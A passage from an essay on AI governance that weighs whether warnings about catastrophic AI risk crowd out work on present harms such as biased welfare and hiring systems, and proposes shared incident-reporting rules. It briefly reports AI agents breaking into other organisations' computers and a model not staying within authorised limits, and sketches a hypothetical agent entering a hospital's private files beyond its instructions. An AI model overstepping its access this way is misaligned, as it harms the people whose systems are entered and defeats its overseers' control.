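| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 | Change in yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | From about $114,000 to $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | From about $333,000 to $550,000 |

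In November 2023 ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timetable. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. The figures don't cover the years since.

The third premise is doubtful for private donors. If Open Philanthropy had dismissed the danger from AI, it might well have spent the money on work against pandemics rather than on audits of hiring software.

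Catastrophic risks and present harms are much more likely to compete for attention inside a single institution with one budget. Britain's AI institute and the International AI Safety Report both cut back their work on bias when they narrowed their scope. In both cases, specialists who could have studied discrimination had to study something else or leave. These are the critics' best examples, although the British government presented its change partly as a way to promote economic growth.

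### Laws

Swoboda and colleagues also looked at legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill could hold back innovation and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order of 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs are possible. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

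Some of their evidence is out of date. Biden's order is no longer in force. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and in October he signed another on companion chatbots. He also vetoed a bill that would have protected workers by limiting employers' use of automated decisions, because he thought its restrictions were too broad and too burdensome for business. There is no sign that fear of extinction played a part in the veto.

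Illinois has legislated on both catastrophic and present harms. Its new AI audits will cover only catastrophic dangers, which alone would look like a clearer case of distraction, but since January 2026 the state has also barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Neither law covers the loans and arrests that worried the Chicago Crusader.

In the autumn of 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that "our top priority in Congress must be to rein in frontier AI labs", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* deplores the fixation on killer AI but welcomes the fact that it has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation.

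Both observations can be true if the total time spent on AI is growing. Suppose a legislature used to spend 40 hours a year on AI, 30 of them on present harms. After a scare it spends 100 hours, 60 on catastrophe and 40 on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 75% to 40%, but the time has risen by ten hours. The scare reduced attention to present harms only if they would have received more than 40 hours without it.

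According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru complains that politicians rely on company press releases instead of asking mathematicians, and that Senator Bernie Sanders's bills follow the announcements ever more quickly. She expects this to produce badly drafted laws, which would help address neither present harms nor catastrophic risks.

### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act seems to offer a natural test, because it covers both kinds of risk. The duty to check hiring, credit and asylum systems for bias was due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it until December 2027. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned. Developers who sign the code of practice for the most capable of those models must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear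 weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For 16 months, the EU can therefore enforce rules about catastrophe but not its main rules on biased scoring.

A critic could fairly call that the wrong order of priorities, but fear of catastrophe is a poor explanation for it, because the reasons given for delay had nothing to do with superintelligence. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay to both sets of duties so that Europe could compete. The Commission defended the postponement as a simplification for business and pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were late.

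The rules for general-purpose models probably survived because they had applied since August 2025, with only the enforcement powers still to come, and because they affect only a few developers, many of them American. The postponed duties fall on large numbers of European businesses that can lobby their governments. The July law also addressed at least one present harm by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

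The Commission had already abandoned another protection for victims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, whether the harm was discrimination or damage done by a runaway agent.

### From safety to action to impact

The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers connected to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this division reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution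 to others. The division would be more reasonable if the other processes had produced stronger protection against bias and misinformation.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit. JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France. A year later New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit. Rishi Sunak, who had convened the Bletchley meeting as prime minister, gave a speech there called "AI Will Improve Your Life", and the former chancellor George Osborne warned that Britain would be left behind if it didn't embrace AI. O'Reilly (2026) points out in *AI will not save us* that by then Sunak had a job with Anthropic and Osborne had one with OpenAI.

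The summit hosts turned from catastrophe to investment and growth, which displaced discrimination as well. If attention to catastrophe had been crowding out discrimination, discrimination should have regained attention then. Concern about catastrophe returned at Bridgetown in November 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, but discrimination was not among the main concerns reported from there.

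### Who gains from the warnings

Attention could drift towards catastrophe without anybody intending it, but the charge of agenda capture is that regulated companies shape which risks the regulator attends to. According to a column in ITWeb, they can do this without writing any rules, by influencing which dangers get attention, whose expertise counts and which remedies seem feasible.

A company could gain from a focus on catastrophe. A rule that applies only to future systems costs nothing until someone builds one, while a duty to test today's products for bias costs money at once. Talk of rogue machines can also shift blame. The Contrarian calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs responsibility so that no person has to bear it. Gebru and Bender make the same complaint about the Hugging Face break-in.

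Warnings may even help to sell the technology. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down, most of whom he thinks meant well, gave its developers free publicity and convinced the American government that language models were vital to the nation. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings increased investment, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry.

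The newsletter Big Technology calls the marketing theory wrong, because the warnings led politicians to demand hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has certainly had setbacks. In August 2026 it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Publicity seems an unlikely reason for either decision, but OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the planned model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. The delays are therefore better evidence that unsafe systems set a developer back than that warnings do.

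Some of the warnings came from outside the companies. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a 2024 complaint to American regulators in which whistle-blowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements stopped employees from reporting safety risks.

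Some executives make the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out "proximate challenges", and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. A company that wants no limits on its next model has as much reason to dismiss catastrophic risks as another company has to emphasize them.

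Companies' motives are therefore a poor guide, and the rules they accept are a more useful one. A company can profit from vague talk of danger and still oppose a law that would let a regulator block its next release. The Paris Call's emphasis on catastrophic dangers is what agenda capture would produce. But the companies' promises in it are voluntary, so they don't protect people from a catastrophe very well either.

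### Whether a small chance is enough

The philosopher Huw Price, replying to the *Nature* editorial, argued that work on catastrophe might be worthwhile even if it does take attention from present harms (Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*). He reasons that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged its rubber seals. Managers had overruled engineers who warned against the launch. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. The explosion killed seven people, and for a danger to everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

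This puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. They have to show that extinction is unlikely enough to ignore, not just that it is unlikely. A hospital accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and Price thinks public debate about AI should accept them for the same reason.

Many critics answer that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that attaching a percentage to a guess only makes it look like mathematics. Price, who had anticipated this objection, says that NASA's engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough, contested expert estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a bad enough outcome. He accepts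 that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the ones claimed for AI are far from tiny.

His reply depends on knowing who the experts are, which Bender disputes. The Challenger engineers had designed the system they were worried about. Nobody has built a superintelligence, as Price admits, so the researchers who fear one are predicting the behaviour of something they have never seen. Still, the lack of a measurement counts against both sides, because without one nobody can show that the chance is above 10% or that it is below one in 10 million.

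Price's argument is enough to justify some work on catastrophe, but it doesn't establish how much. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and an ordinary public-health programme can save more lives. The case for putting catastrophe first requires a much higher probability or a great deal of weight on future generations. Price wanted one community to work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, and regretted the quarrel between the two camps. A government that agreed with him would still have to decide whether to assign its next ten inspectors to frontier models or hiring software.

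## Mandates that would cover both kinds of risk

A government that can't decide whether to focus on frontier models or hiring software could give its inspectors powers that help with both, such as a right to receive incident reports promptly. Its advisers could support this even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend this sort of deal. Lawyers call it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it.

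### Agreement without shared reasons

The idea comes from American legal theory. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how judges who disagree about morality manage to decide so many cases together. He answered that they agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, without trying to agree on the larger theory. Legislators can do the same. One may support a law to protect endangered species out of a sense of duty to nature, while another hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

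Sunstein contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", which relies more on people agreeing on abstract principles even when they disagree about particular cases. AI policy already has plenty of abstract principles, such as the G20's support for fairness. An incompletely theorized agreement would start from something more specific, such as a deadline for reporting a break-in.

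Stix and Maas say such an agreement requires that the underlying dispute be unlikely to end soon and that a shared practical problem be urgent. The first condition seems to hold for AI, since worried and sceptical forecasters still disagreed widely after eight weeks of structured argument in 2023. Stix and Maas acknowledge that the second is a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks AI policy can wait has little reason to accept the agreement.

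They also argue that divided experts lose influence because politicians treat them as rival interest groups. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These examples give the argument some support, but the missile scientists already agreed about the main danger, whereas the two sides of the AI dispute do not.

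Such agreements can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has settled their limits. A hasty agreement might also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst result would be agreement on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", that hides the dispute without changing what anyone does.

### Measures that both sides can want

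Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation, surveillance and the publication of research that people could misuse. Someone who objects to today's surveillance companies could support the same privacy rules as someone who fears that a future government will use AI to impose its values permanently.

The table applies their idea to five other measures. The entries are judgements about what each side might want.

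| Measure | Its use against discrimination | Its use against catastrophe | Where agreement may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders compare error rates between groups | Outsiders look for dangerous abilities | Which tests come first |
| Incident reporting | Victims learn that others had the same problem | Governments learn from near misses | What counts as serious |
| Liability | Victims get compensation | Developers have a reason to take precautions | Whether payment afterwards is enough |
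| Whistle-blower protection | Caseworkers can reveal a faulty system | Laboratory staff can reveal a dangerous test | How much secret information they may disclose |
| Access for outside researchers | They can study decisions and records | They can study models and logs | How to protect personal data and model weights |

Liability would satisfy people worried about near-term harms more than people who fear a catastrophe. A court can order a welfare agency to repay a family it wrongly accused of fraud, but it can't compensate anyone for human extinction. People who fear a catastrophe will therefore also want a regulator that can stop an AI system from being released.

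### One reporting duty, two cases

Suppose Veldonia, the invented country that failed its audit earlier, passes one reporting law for all AI systems. Operators must report serious incidents to a national AI office, which sends a summary to an international registry.

In the first case, the welfare ministry's software wrongly accuses people of fraud, and makes this mistake more often with members of an ethnic minority. In the second, a company tells an AI agent to collect published hospital statistics, and the agent breaks into a hospital's private files. A sensible law might treat them like this:

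| | Biased benefits system | Agent that exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Who may notice first | Claimants, advice charities, appeal judges | The company's security staff or the hospital |
| What triggers a report | A gap between groups that chance is unlikely to explain | One unauthorised entry, even if it does no damage |
| What the report contains | Error rates by group, appeal results, number of people affected | Instructions, logs, model version, systems entered |
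| Who receives it | AI office, equality regulator, people accused | AI office, cybersecurity agency, hospital |
| Deadline | 30 days after a quarterly check finds the gap | One day for the hospital, three for the two agencies |
| Expertise needed | Statistics, welfare law, casework | Computer security, model behaviour |
| First response | Suspend accusations and reopen old cases | Cut off the agent, keep the logs, stop similar runs |

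The deadlines differ because bias can't be detected from a single decision. Suppose the software checks 100 claims a week from the minority and wrongly accuses 3% of those claimants, compared with 1% of everyone else. In an average week it falsely accuses three of them, compared with one under equal treatment. But even under equal treatment, three or more false accusations would occur by chance in about 8% of weeks, so a weekly test would raise many false alarms. After 13 weeks the expected totals are 39 and 13, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

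The ministry may need longer than that in practice. It often learns that an accusation was false only when the claimant appeals, and some never do. It also needs to know claimants' ethnicity, which many agencies don't record. The company doesn't have these problems, because a single log entry can show that its agent accessed something it shouldn't have.

A single threshold would miss one case or the other. If the law covered only incidents that harmed at least 1,000 people, the company could stay silent about the hospital because nobody had been harmed yet. If it covered only models above a compute threshold, it would not apply to the ministry's simple software. Governments that want to build on the Paris Call's promise of incident alerts would therefore need two definitions of an incident.

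The two cases can still share a reporting form, a penalty for failing to report and a registry. The registry would be useful in the first case if the ministry had bought its software abroad, since other buyers could then check for the same bias. In the second case, it could help if the hospital was in another country.

Both cases involve people's decisions as well as software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside AI companies, and that assessors should examine the organisation around a system as well as the model. The ministry's caseworkers may accept false accusations because a manager has set them a target for catching fraud. The company's engineers may have tried to save time by giving the agent too much access.

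### Three ways to divide the work

An international body could handle both kinds of report itself, or governments could split the work. Each arrangement could fail in a way that its founders should anticipate.

| Design | Main gain | Likely failure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with a broad mandate | Shared records, and no argument over who handles a mixed case | Diluted focus, or neglect of whichever subject loses political support | A reserved budget for each subject |
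| Separate bodies for rights and catastrophic risk | Clear purposes and specialised staff | Unequal money, and cases that neither body accepts | Joint funding rules and a duty to pass on reports |
| A broad forum with a narrow technical agency | Any state can raise any harm, while the agency concentrates on frontier models | The agency inspects while the forum only talks | Investigators for present harms as well |

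Suppose a single body can investigate 100 incidents a year, and it receives 400 reports of biased decisions and 120 of AI agents exceeding their instructions. If it ranks reports by the worst thing that could follow, all 100 investigations might go to agent incidents. If it picks reports at random, it would investigate about 77 bias reports and 23 agent reports. That would leave about 97 agent incidents uninvestigated, any of which might have been an early warning of a disaster.

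Reserving 50 places for each subject would stop either from disappearing. Governments could agree on that number without agreeing how much future generations count, which would make it an incompletely theorized agreement too. But a government can quickly rewrite a broad mandate, as Britain did with its AI institute, so the founders would need to put the reserved share in the treaty.

Consulting both sides is a weaker safeguard. The civil-society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Algorithm Audit, which work on AI's effects on people's rights, as well as SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which work on extreme risks. That edition still dropped the separate chapter on bias. The UN Scientific Panel also has a broad remit, but it chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief.

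Separate bodies would prevent a single director from neglecting one kind of risk, but governments could still underfund one of the bodies. Governments fear attacks on their own computers and may pay generously to prevent them, but they may be less willing to fund a rights body that would often investigate them. Some cases would also fit neither body well. When an advanced model makes sexual images of children, for example, the rights body might lack the engineers to examine the model, and the catastrophe body might consider the case outside its job.

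Governments are already moving towards a broad forum with a narrow agency. The UN's Global Dialogue covers many subjects, and the leaders who signed the September 2026 call want an institution for frontier models. This is probably the easiest design to start, because the agency could be small and would need power over only a few companies. But without investigators for present harms, the design would have the same fault that critics found in the 2023 proposal. Kasirzadeh's network of bodies for particular sectors could supply those investigators if it had funding.

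### Proposals that try to join the two

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote in *Science* that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They considered the mainly technical research agenda inadequate, and their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, called for a "sociotechnical" approach to both current and potential dangers.

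Chen and Metcalf (2024), in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, explain that this means studying the bureaucracy, working practices, social conventions and power around a system as well as its engineering. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a workshop, co-organised by Lazar, that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. This work affects whom an institution should hire, though it doesn't amount to a design for one. A body staffed only by engineers would be ill equipped for the benefits case and would probably miss some of the causes of the hospital break-in.

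In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers to find out what safety researchers work on, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on extinction. They argue that equating safety with extinction puts off researchers who have other motives, misleads the public and gives people who doubt the danger a reason to resist safety measures.

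The review supports a broad view of safety research, but it provides much less evidence about discrimination. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", but not "fair" or "bias", so they would have missed many studies of discrimination. They acknowledge that the review also leaves out much of the safety research in preprints, company reports and online forums. Their search ended in November 2023.

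*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers an even broader definition, under which safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would clearly cover discrimination, but a treaty that defined safety this way would give its agency almost unlimited work.

The Elders, a group that includes former presidents and prime ministers, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration with support from people on both sides of the dispute. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have warned about losing control of AI, and Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who are better known for studying AI's social effects. Alondra Nelson also signed it. The declaration names three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. It says AI safety "must be broadened to include its social,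 political, and economic impact".

The Elders' emphasis has changed. *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* dates their call for an international AI safety body to May 2023, when they called AI an existential threat and wanted an arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. The Elders (2024) still used the word "existential", but added "more immediate risks". The 2026 declaration warns of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but does not mention extinction or loss of control, or ask for a particular institution, law or deadline. It may have attracted such varied signatories partly because it is so general, but that generality is the weakness Stix and Maas warned about.

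Harris and Deb are more specific about what a joint institution would do. Their Interim International AI Institution would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years and then, if all went well, pass to the UN. It would help governments write compatible laws and try out a worldwide system for licensing and registering AI. It would also search for tools that make abusive images and write guidelines on both discrimination and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Harris and Deb want one institution to do all this at first so that specialists can learn from one another, though the activities might later need separate institutions.

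They expect the cost to be tens of millions of dollars. If donors gave $30 million, an institution with 55 experts could spend about $180,000 a year on each, including travel and meetings. That might pay for the legal advice and guidelines, but hardly for the worldwide pool of computing power for researchers that is also on their list.

Harris and Deb cite as a precedent the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised to UN causes in 1997, while the United States was withholding its dues. But a donor who cared about only one kind of risk could steer the institution's work toward it, and Harris and Deb want checks on the funders' power. Deb works for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he knows how foundations operate but also belongs to the group that would gain influence.

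### Sceptics on both sides

Brian Chen, who co-wrote the explanation of sociotechnical approaches, doesn't want people who study present harms to campaign in the name of safety. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI safety broadly enough to include threats to individuals as well as to humanity. He thought her definition was clever politics that could limit what reformers can ask for.

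Chen compares AI safety with American policing, drawing on the work of the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. She argues that when President Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence", it also made police violence seem legitimate if officers followed procedure. Reformers improved the procedures while the prison system grew. Chen fears that AI safety will likewise produce audits and reporting requirements but leave companies free to keep extracting data and weakening workers' power.

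His objection applies to Veldonia's law. A ministry could report its error rates every quarter, reduce the gap between groups, and still score poor people for signs of fraud. The law would be stronger if the AI office could also ban a practice, as the EU has done with some uses of AI. But an international body would probably agree more easily to require reports than to ban a practice.

People who fear catastrophe, by contrast, worry that working only on algorithmic harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, according to Bristow and colleagues. A joint body would cover both kinds of risk, but its staff might spend most of their time on algorithmic harms because these are much more common. Ho and colleagues wanted a narrow mandate partly to keep an institution from being overwhelmed in this way.

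The two groups may also want to spend the same budget differently, because they often disagree about how much weight to give future generations and the worst off. A shared office wouldn't remove that disagreement, and its directors would face it whenever they hired someone.

Stix and Maas don't propose a full merger. They expect some projects to matter to only one group, and they think a field benefits from different approaches. Two campaigns could therefore support the same reporting law and stay separate. An organisation that helps welfare claimants could use the ministry's reports in court while demanding that the ministry stop scoring people.
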